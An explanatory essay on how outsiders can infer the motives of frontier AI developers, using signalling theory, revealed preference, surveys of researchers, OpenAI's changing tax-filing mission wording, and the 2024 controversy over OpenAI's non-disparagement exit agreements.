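# Inferring the motives of frontier AI developers from what they say and what they do

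## How a motive can be inferred from words and conduct

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and all of them declare a purpose beyond selling software. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to help the world come safely through the transition to very powerful AI. Google DeepMind says it aims to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, Meta to give everyone a superintelligence of their own, and xAI to understand the universe. Their technical goals differ less than their mission statements. Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that several American developers are explicitly trying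 to build systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks.

Powerful AI systems would give their owners a great deal of discretion, so outsiders have reason to ask whether a company's stated mission guides it or only describes it. Motives for building such systems include public benefit, profit, the prestige of being first, curiosity about whether it can be done at all, and power over rivals, governments or the general course of events. One person can easily have all of these motives, and the practical question is which prevails when they conflict.

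The inference also depends on whose motive is at issue. A founder may want to be remembered, a researcher may want to prevent a catastrophe, and an investor in the same company may want a return. The company itself has a motive only in a weaker sense, which is whatever its charter, board, voting shares and pay arrangements direct its managers to do. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes partial preferences, which rank options in one respect (such as cost or safety), from a total preference, which ranks them all things considered. Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining partial preferences into a total one can meet four plausible conditions and always produce a complete and consistent ranking. A company whose founders, staff and investors want different things may therefore have no single ranking for an outsider to discover.

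### Cheap talk

A mission statement costs almost nothing to publish and does not by itself bind anyone. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still convey information, and that it conveys more when the sender and receiver want similar things.

Suppose that a developer knows how safe its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator decides how much freedom to allow the developer and wants it to equal the model's safety level. The developer wants that level plus a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom granted and the freedom it wanted. If the regulator took every report at face value, a developer with a safety level of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. The regulator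 can work this out, so exact reports aren't credible.

A coarse report can keep it. The developer says only which interval the truth lies in, and the regulator grants the midpoint of that interval. *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), derives where the boundaries between intervals must fall. A developer whose model sits on a boundary must be indifferent between reporting the interval just below and the one just above, so the freedom it wants, the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length a, then N intervals have a total length of Na + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since a must be positive, the most intervals the developer can convey is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

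With a bias of 0.01, reports can divide developers into at most seven intervals. With a bias of 0.1, the maximum is two, and *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works out this case. One interval runs from 0 to 0.3 and the other from 0.3 to 1. The regulator grants 0.15 after the low report and 0.65 after the high one. A developer at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, and every developer below 0.3 does better by sending the low report. The regulator's average squared error falls to about 0.031, from 0.083 with no report. Once the bias reaches 0.25, two intervals are no longer possible. Every developer would send whichever report earned more freedom, so the regulator would learn nothing.

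A developer's assurance of safety is therefore more informative to a regulator the closer their interests are. A company with a great deal to gain from a quick release conveys nothing by assurance alone, even when the assurance is true, because a company with an unsafe model would give the same one. Where interests are closer, the regulator can believe a rough statement ("this model needs restrictions") but should still discount a precise one. The intervals also widen towards the top of the scale, the direction in which the developer wants to push, so admissions are more exact than reassurances. Jiang mentions a related finding by Morgan and Stocken that when investors are unsure whether a stock analyst's interests match their own, bad news can be credible while good news is not.

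The model must be applied with care to questions about motives, because it assumes that the regulator already knows b. An outsider who asks about a developer's motives is trying to learn how large b is, and a developer with a large bias has an incentive to claim a small one. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that AI companies' explicit ethical commitments cannot on their own signal ethical intent. They become signals only if the companies that make them also reliably act on them.

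Few corporate statements are pure cheap talk, however. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. A blog post about the good of humanity is close to the cheap-talk end. Testimony under oath is further from it because the law punishes lying, so the same sentence deserves more weight in testimony than in a blog post.

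### Costly signals

In Crawford and Sobel's model, both sides do better on average when more information gets through. An honest developer therefore has its own reasons to look for something more convincing than words. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the classic account of how this can work. It concerns employers who cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring.

Spence imagined two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive group y, counting money, time and effort, and costs the more productive group half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers will get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between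 1 and 2. The employer can then tell the groups apart perfectly, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything useful.

The same reasoning applies to developers. Let R stand for what a company gains when outsiders believe in its mission, such as easier recruitment, friendlier regulators and loyal customers. In Spence's example, R is 1, the difference in pay. An act separates mission-driven from profit-driven developers if the mission-driven ones value what they give up at less than R and the profit-driven ones value it at more than R. If both types value the sacrifice equally, both will make it or neither will, so observers learn nothing about motive, however large the sacrifice. The two types plausibly value the sacrifice differently when it is money, because a developer that cares little about extra revenue gives up little that it values.

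Spence noted that an attribute can be a signal for some kinds of job and not others, because the difficulty of acquiring it may depend on one ability and not another. Similarly, a founder who craves prestige might turn down money as readily as one who wants to benefit the public, so a refusal can count heavily against a profit motive without counting against a desire for prestige. The employers in Spence's model also eventually learn how productive their recruits are and revise their beliefs. Observers can't check a developer's motive this way, so someone who misjudges what an act costs a profit-driven company may go on misjudging it for years.

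In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied this literature to AI in a brief called *Decoding Intentions*. The brief describes four mechanisms from political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which classifies costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does or what happens later.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later events? | AI example from CSET |
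|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, later conduct can offset them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily |

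Most real signals combine these types of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which costs money to build (sunk) and to maintain (installment). A developer's testing laboratory has the same structure. The upkeep is less certain because a company can stop paying for it, and Quek remarks that a sender may then need to tie its hands as well. OpenAI's original nonprofit status was a commitment of that sort. CSET's case study of language models counted Anthropic's delayed release of its chatbot, Claude, as an installment cost.

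The mechanisms differ in how well they reveal a motive. A testing laboratory is expensive, but a profit-driven company also needs models that work, so spending on a laboratory may not show whether a company is driven by profit. A company that makes a public promise faces no penalty until it breaks the promise, and then only the penalty that customers, staff or courts choose to impose.

Quek also tested which signals people believe. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one country threatens another with war over territory, and he varied the type of cost and its size (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale). All four types made the threat more credible at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did at a cost of 2. The experiment measured whether people believed the threat, not whether they were right to, and it concerned states at the edge of war. For judging companies,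 it is mainly a warning that a signal's effect on an audience is separate from its value as evidence.

Patell and Guest describe two ways that powerful AI makes it harder for a government to reassure its rivals. The first is the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial beside what a government could gain once it has the technology, so an aggressive government can behave well until then and then break its word. The second is type shift, which means that leaders may be replaced or change their minds. Both problems apply to companies in much the same way. A start-up's sacrifice is evidence about the people who ran it at the time, but weaker evidence about the same company once it is worth a hundred times as much.

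Outsiders must also be able to see that the sender has given something up. The AI policy researcher Brundage explains in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that this is hard for AI developers, because the information that would show an organisation to be harmless may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Brundage suggests neutral auditors who can vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, and rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. These measures could show that a company is careful but not why, since a company can be careful purely because accidents are bad for business.

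### Revealed preference

Another approach, called revealed preference, infers preferences from choices rather than messages. If a company could have had either A or B and took A, the observer concludes that it preferred A. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, an idea that remains influential in economics. The method appeals to people studying AI companies because budgets and contracts are harder to fake than statements of purpose.

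The best-known critic of the method is the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. In a passage from the 1977 essay "Rational Fools" that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, idea of what ought to happen and actual choices. These can differ. Sen distinguished three types of motivation, which Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's illustration of the last two. If knowing that someone is torturing others makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and you are better off when the torture stops. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment.

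When people act out of commitment, their choices are no longer a reliable guide to what is good for them. A board that turns down a contract because of a past promise to its staff may wish it had never made the promise. Its refusal shows that it keeps its word, but gives little evidence of how much it wants money.

Choice also depends on belief. Two people might both care only about preventing a catastrophe. One thinks that rivals will build dangerous AI whatever anyone does, and starts a company to get there first. The other thinks that governments could still agree on a halt, and campaigns for one. They make opposite choices even though they have the same preferences, so an observer who infers preferences from conduct alone will get at least one of them wrong.

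People may also disguise their motives. Outside *Rational Fools*, Sen argued that revealed preference never did away with hidden mental states, since the word "reveal" presupposes that there is something behind the behaviour. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* concludes from this that conduct may serve covert ends, and that one of a person's preferences may be to conceal the others. Some economists would reply that preferences are only a shorthand for patterns of behaviour, which leaves nothing to conceal. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue against this view and treat preferences as real things that science cannot observe directly, like electrons. Anyone who asks whether a company means what it says already assumes that preferences are real in this sense, at least for the people in the company.

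### The stay-at-the-frontier argument

The problem of belief is especially acute for AI companies because of how safety-minded developers explain building the technology they warn about. They argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company takes part. They also argue that the companies with the leading models will have the most influence over how it turns out, because those companies can do safety research on the most capable systems, set habits that the rest of the industry copies, and speak to governments with authority. By this reasoning, a developer that wants AI to go well must raise money, sell products and keep releasing better models, since training a leading model is extremely expensive.

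A developer that wants to stay at the frontier for the sake of its mission must raise a lot of money, and so must one that wants to get rich. When two motives predict the same conduct, they are observationally equivalent, and we cannot tell from the conduct which one a developer has. *Slow Takes* (2026), a podcast on AI news, reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in the spring of 2026, and that on 1 June it confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing. Someone who believes in the company's mission would have predicted the funding round because staying at the frontier is expensive, and a sceptic would have predicted it because it helps make the company's owners very rich.

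A prompt release is also consistent with either a profit motive or a sense of mission. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), points out that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. That gives a profit-driven company a strong reason to release promptly, and a mission-driven company has the same reason if it needs the revenue to train the next model. In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay calling for an option to slow AI development, and about a week later it released a new frontier model, Fable, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. A sincere company that accepted the stay-at-the-frontier argument would do the same, though the sequence looks like hypocrisy to some readers.

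Even heavy losses are weak evidence about a developer's motives. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a 2026 essay on the company's commercial position, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars on leading models that cheaper open ones soon imitate. Profit-seeking investors routinely accept early losses, so these losses are not a sacrifice in Spence's sense. Stratechery finds Anthropic's actions quite understandable as business decisions, but considers the company's justifications for them unusual.

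Competition can make the companies look still more alike. Rosenstock warns that expensive signals may be incompatible with commercial success. If so, developers that make large sacrifices tend to fall behind the frontier, and an observer who studies only frontier developers will mostly see those whose conduct was compatible with profit, whatever their motives.

The stay-at-the-frontier argument may well be correct, but fundraising and releases are poor evidence for either side. Better evidence comes from situations where the two motives would lead to different choices. A developer that wants the lead for the sake of influence should sometimes give up some of that lead, for instance by holding back a model when the delay would make it safer, or by accepting a rule that binds it as well as its rivals. A profit-driven developer will do so only when it expects to make up the loss in some other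 way.

### A worked example

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change an observer's beliefs. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The observer multiplies their prior odds by this ratio to get the updated odds. All the figures below are invented and based on the simplifying assumption that a developer is either purely mission-driven or purely profit-driven.

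| Evidence | Probability if mission-driven | Probability if profit-driven | Likelihood ratio | Probability of mission afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| The company closes a large funding round | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 48.6% |
| It then refuses a lucrative contract | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 85.0% |
| The same refusal, if it also wins customers | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 65.5% |

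The observer begins at even odds between mission and profit. The funding round is nearly as likely under either motive, so it barely changes the probability that the company is mission-driven. Ten such rounds would not make a strong case for profit either, because a company that has raised money once will almost certainly raise it again whatever its motive, so the later rounds have likelihood ratios even closer to 1.

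A mission-driven developer would refuse the contract in three cases out of ten, and a profit-driven one in one case out of twenty. The refusal is therefore six times as likely if the company is mission-driven, which raises the probability that it is from 48.6% to 85%. Had the company accepted, the ratio would have been 0.70 to 0.95, and the probability would have fallen to about 41%. Accepting would be weak evidence of a profit motive because most mission-driven developers would also accept.

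The last row is an alternative to the one above it. Suppose the refusal makes the news and brings in customers who like a company with principles. Refusing is then a tolerable commercial decision, and a profit-driven developer would refuse three times as often as before. In Spence's terms, the benefit R has risen towards what the act costs a profit-driven sender, so the signal is less able to separate profit-driven senders from others. The probability reaches only 65.5%. Two observers who agree on every fact about the refusal can therefore end up almost 20 percentage points apart, only because they disagree about how much business it was likely to bring in.

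## What mission statements and surveys of researchers show

A single mission statement is weak evidence of a developer's motives, since a developer can easily write one whether or not it is sincere, but researchers can look for patterns across dozens of them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has done this twice for projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72. Other researchers have asked people who work on AI what they believe, whom they trust and, more rarely, why they do the work.

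### Stated goals as data

Fitzgerald and colleagues read websites, papers and press articles about each project and sorted its stated goals into categories, mainly benefiting humanity, advancing knowledge and making a profit. They call the method interpretive, and they changed a few of the 2017 classifications after reconsidering them.

In 2017, companies developing AGI tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity, while academic projects said they wanted to advance knowledge. The same was true in 2020, when more than half of all projects stated humanitarian goals. About half of the projects were in private companies, and many planned to sell AGI as a product, but few of those said they wanted to make a profit. Fitzgerald and colleagues caution that companies may seek profit without saying so.

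The count grew from 45 projects to 72 mostly because the team searched more widely, finding 70 projects that were already active in 2017. Many of the additions were small companies with humanitarian mission statements, so the rise in humanitarian goals between the two surveys is weak evidence that motives in the field changed.

Companies probably sound more altruistic than universities in these results because each kind of institution says what its audience wants to hear. Academics answer to funders and colleagues who reward discoveries, while companies have to reassure customers, regulators and recruits. If so, a profit-driven company is almost as likely as a mission-driven one to declare a humanitarian goal, so the declaration is weak evidence of its motives, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. It would be more informative for a company to say openly that its goal is profit, because so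 few do.

Companies with humanitarian goals were often active on AI safety, and academic projects mostly were not. This is limited evidence that stated goals predict conduct, because the survey counted a project as active on safety if it either worked on the problem or merely stated support for other people's work. Part of the correlation is therefore between one statement and another. The team also found many projects that said they focused on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and counted these separately.

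### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

Changes in one company's wording over time may reveal more than a comparison between companies. OpenAI's nonprofit must describe its mission in its annual tax return to the US Internal Revenue Service. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) lists the wording for each year from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
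| 2016 | To advance "digital intelligence" for the good of humanity "as a whole"; to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build safe AI; to share plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the sentence about sharing plans and working as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Changes "digital intelligence" to general-purpose AI; OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself |
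| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaces the whole text with one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

A mission statement in a tax return carries slightly more weight than a blog post, because an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury and, as Willison notes, the IRS can use the mission to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. But a mission statement expresses an aspiration, and it would be very hard to prove that an aspiration was false.

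The 2024 return drew attention after Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the word "safely" was missing from the mission. The word had been there for only two years, 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier filing as Fortune (2026) reported, although the earlier versions did mention "safe AI technology". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still refers to building AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its list of the year's achievements. The new mission sentence is also almost the same as the description of the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The deletion is therefore only weak evidence that the company stopped caring about safety.

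The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which matters more to the question of profit. In March 2019, OpenAI had announced a "capped-profit" company that could pay investors a limited return. The nonprofit's tax return for 2020 mentions this company but still describes the mission as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. So does its tax return for 2023, which chief executive Sam Altman signed in November 2024. Using the mission statement to date a change in OpenAI's aims would therefore put the change at least five years after it took on investors.

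The phrase may have described only the nonprofit parent, which never had to earn a return. But the parent, which had 113 employees in 2018 according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a summary of that year's tax return, had only one by 2024. Almost everyone building OpenAI's models by then worked for the companies underneath it. According to the 2024 return, those companies are legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission, but how far that obligation constrains them depends on who controls the board, not on how the mission is worded.

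### Surveys of AI researchers

Three large surveys have asked researchers for their views on AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports whom researchers trusted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a survey by the research group AI Impacts published in a journal in October 2025, reports their forecasts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by University College London (UCL).

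| Survey | Respondents | Date of survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 authors of papers at two leading conferences | September–October 2019 | How far do you trust each organisation to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests? | Scientific bodies scored highest; OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored better than other companies, and Facebook worst among the American ones |
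| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors of papers at six leading venues | October 2023 | How likely is advanced AI to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction? | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, said at least 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | June–July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8%, existential risk 3% |

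Of the three questions, the one about trust comes closest to measuring motives. However, a researcher might trust Google to act in the public interest because it has a reputation to protect or because regulators are watching it, without thinking that its managers are public-spirited. The answers are also dated, since the survey took place three years before ChatGPT, before Anthropic existed, and only six months after OpenAI announced its capped-profit company.

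The other two surveys seem to disagree about extinction because they asked different questions. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. UCL's researchers also counted worries about alignment and control (4%) separately from existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Asking for a probability does encourage people to take a possibility seriously, but if they can name only their greatest worry, the results leave out all their others.

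Wording has a large effect even on plainer questions. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Questions about people's own motives are more delicate, so their wording would need careful testing.

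These surveys show that many researchers with no stake in AI companies' products take the danger of extinction seriously. This weakens the common suspicion that AI executives talk about extinction only to make their products sound powerful, and an executive who warns of it may well be sincere. But the executive's motive for building AI can't be inferred from that belief alone. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might build it to make it safer, or because the winner will be extraordinarily rich in the meantime.

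*Visions, values, voices* (2025), UCL's first report on its survey, found a sense among researchers that AI is inevitable, which is a premise of the stay-at-the-frontier argument. The belief's popularity among people who mostly work outside frontier developers suggests that those developers did not simply invent it as an excuse, though it is a convenient one.

The main limitation of these surveys for judging frontier developers is that most respondents work elsewhere. In the UCL survey, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The remaining 23% included people in government as well as industry, so staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and their closest rivals can only have been a fraction of that group. The other two surveys drew on people who had published conference and journal papers, most of whom also work outside these companies.

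### Interviews inside the companies

Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who covers the culture of the AI industry, has asked staff at frontier developers directly about their reasons. In June 2026 she described these conversations on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. She would talk off the record for an hour with a researcher, sometimes a friend or acquaintance and sometimes a stranger, about AI's effects on the world. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all had no idea, because they expected so few jobs to be left. She then asked why they were building AI.

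Sun judged that the most common answer was hope. If AI goes well, it could cure diseases, make goods very cheap and free people from unpleasant work, and many researchers think that is worth a painful transition. Others told her that someone would build superintelligence whatever they did. A worried employee at Anthropic might reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on without Anthropic, so it is better to stay and make the technology safer.

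Researchers also mentioned money, often alongside other motives. Some expected that people without shares in an AI company would have no economic power once machines could do most work, and wanted to keep themselves and their children out of what Silicon Valley calls the "permanent underclass". Sun also met a few influential people in the wider AI community who did not mind whether humans stayed in charge, or preferred that they did not. One was more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years. She doesn't think these views are common inside the companies.

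People can take the same job out of hope, fatalism or financial self-interest, so observational equivalence makes it hard to infer the motives of individual employees as well as those of companies.

Sun's conversations are the most direct evidence here, but it is hard to know how far they generalise. She chose whom to speak to, partly from her own circle, and nobody else can check what was said. She gives only an impression of which motives are common. She warns that talk of a permanent underclass is partly an edgy joke, but she takes it seriously because she has seen people act on it, including independent writers and policy advocates who gave up that work for jobs at AI companies. However, belief in the mission would explain their moves just as well.

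A larger survey of staff may fill some of this gap. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who want to raise concerns, has invited anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to answer an anonymous questionnaire. It asks whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist. In June 2026 AIWI was still collecting responses and promising a report.

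The answers could show whether a company listens to its staff about danger, which is useful evidence about its conduct. They would be less useful for comparing companies, because respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI doesn't intend to rank the companies. The survey topics also don't include why people took their jobs. AIWI plans to screen out impostors with trivia that only insiders would know, but it can't verify anonymous respondents individually.

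### Why sincere staff are not enough

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. "I want to cure cancer" is a more attractive reason for taking a job than "I want to be rich". Anonymity reduces the pressure but does not remove it, since people also like to look good to themselves. Hypothetical sacrifices are especially easy to promise, because people can promise them without giving anything up. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, for example, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

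Self-selection is a separate problem, because the people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. If 30% of researchers hold some view and are twice as likely as the rest to respond, they will make up 46% of the sample. UCL invited 99,516 people, 7.6% of whom started the questionnaire, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the number invited. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but such a check can only compare characteristics known for everyone invited, which don't include opinions. People who sign public statements such as "Pacing the Frontier" also select themselves.

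Surveys of AI companies' employees are also skewed by who works there. People who think that building frontier AI is wrong mostly don't apply, and some employees who come to think so leave. Even if every employee answered honestly, a survey would therefore overstate how convincing people who understand the technology find the case for building it.

Self-deception is harder to correct for, because it can distort even anonymous, honest answers. A researcher might join a company for the pay, hold shares worth millions, and gradually become convinced that the world is safer with people like them working on frontier AI. The belief would be sincere, and it might be true. But the researcher would have a strong incentive to believe it, and might not know whether they would have done so without the shares. Asking about their motives would therefore reveal only what they believe their motives to be.

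Even if every researcher at a company worked there for the good of humanity, the company itself could still be driven by profit. Such a company would want to hire them, since people who believe in a mission may work harder, stay longer or accept less money than a rival would pay. Profit-driven and mission-driven companies would then both have sincere staff, so an outsider could not tell them apart by interviewing employees. Executives and boards, who may have other aims, decide when to release a model, whose money to take and which contracts to sign.

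Sincere staff can still change what a company does. Sun points out that very few people have the skills to build frontier models, which is why companies offer some of them pay packages of $100 million. If enough of them would leave over a broken promise, even managers who care only about profit have a reason to keep the promise. The company would then behave as if it were mission-driven for as long as its researchers were hard to replace and willing to leave.

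## Employee letters, resignations and the agreements that silenced staff

Former employees are some of the best witnesses to how a frontier developer makes decisions, because they have worked inside it and no longer depend on it for a salary. Until May 2024, however, people who left OpenAI risked losing a large amount of money if they criticised it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. In the passage that Willison quotes, Piper reported that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

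Few employees expected this. Their onboarding paperwork required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, which usually means only that both sides give up legal claims against each other. OpenAI's version also contained the confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to accept. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called threatening to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

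Sam Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the threat but should have. Vox then published documents that Altman had signed in April 2023. They set up the holding company for employees' equity and gave OpenAI sweeping powers over that equity. Gizmodo took them to suggest that Altman did know. His signature counts against his account but doesn't settle the matter, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely.

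On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where, as Quartz noted, the company had also promised not to criticise them. The threat of losing equity could still have kept people quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out. The reversal is weak evidence of motive because it came about a week after the first story, when almost any company would have wanted to end the scandal.

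The original terms are somewhat more informative. A lifelong ban on criticism goes much further than protecting trade secrets, which every developer has. A company that puts public benefit first should want the public to hear about dangers, so such a ban is more likely from a company that puts its reputation or valuation first. This is only modest evidence, because lawyers may have drafted the terms without much thought from the leadership, and a mission-driven company may also believe that its good name helps its mission.

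### What silence shows

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a company has a serious safety problem that its former employees know about. If speaking out costs them nothing, perhaps half would criticise the company when the problem is real, and a tenth would criticise it for other reasons when it isn't. If speaking out costs them a fortune, both figures fall, but the second falls by a larger proportion, since few people would give up a million dollars over a minor complaint. The figures below are invented.

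| | Speaking is free | Speaking costs vested equity |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a leaver criticises the company if the problem is real | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Probability that a leaver criticises it if there is no such problem | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Likelihood ratio from one leaver's silence | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Likelihood ratio from one leaver's criticism | 5 | 10 |

If departing employees can speak without penalty and each decides independently, the silence of 20 of them would all but rule out a serious problem. If speaking would cost them their equity, an observer who began at 50% would still put the probability of a problem at about 32% after 20 silent departures. A single critic would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 91%.

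The secrecy clause made matters worse. Before May 2024, most outsiders didn't know that people leaving OpenAI faced a penalty for speaking out, so they would naturally have interpreted silence as if there were no penalty.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, left without signing the non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity that he put at about 85% or more of his family's net worth. He kept it in the end, but he made the decision expecting to lose it, and few people would accept such a loss for a complaint they did not believe. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he was sincere when he said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly, but weaker evidence that he was right about them.

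Staff at other companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, though it had not tied them to vested equity. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes how Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company. Most OpenAI staff can lose their jobs at any time, and they would lose future payouts as well.

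OpenAI has since published the most detailed whistleblowing policy of any frontier developer. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI also found that the policy's promises against retaliation were not legally binding beyond what the law already required. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a whistleblowing policy.

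People who care about safety may also stay silent for the sake of the mission. Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on AI risk for the US State Department, spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that many of those with concerns feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. This is the stay-at-the-frontier argument applied to a single career, and it would keep the most safety-minded employees quiet even without a contract that silenced them.

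### Two warnings about OpenAI

The first large joint statement, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), followed within two weeks of OpenAI's reversal. It warned of risks ranging from greater inequality to human extinction, and argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. It asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk and to support a culture of open criticism. The Hill counted 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind.

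Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out on the day the letter appeared that it contained little evidence of specific wrongdoing. The signatories said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. That is plausible, but someone with nothing to reveal could say the same. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important.

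Kokotajlo did give the press one specific example. He said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first and later confirmed it. The episode is better evidence about Microsoft than about OpenAI's leaders, but it shows how much more useful a claim is when someone can check it.

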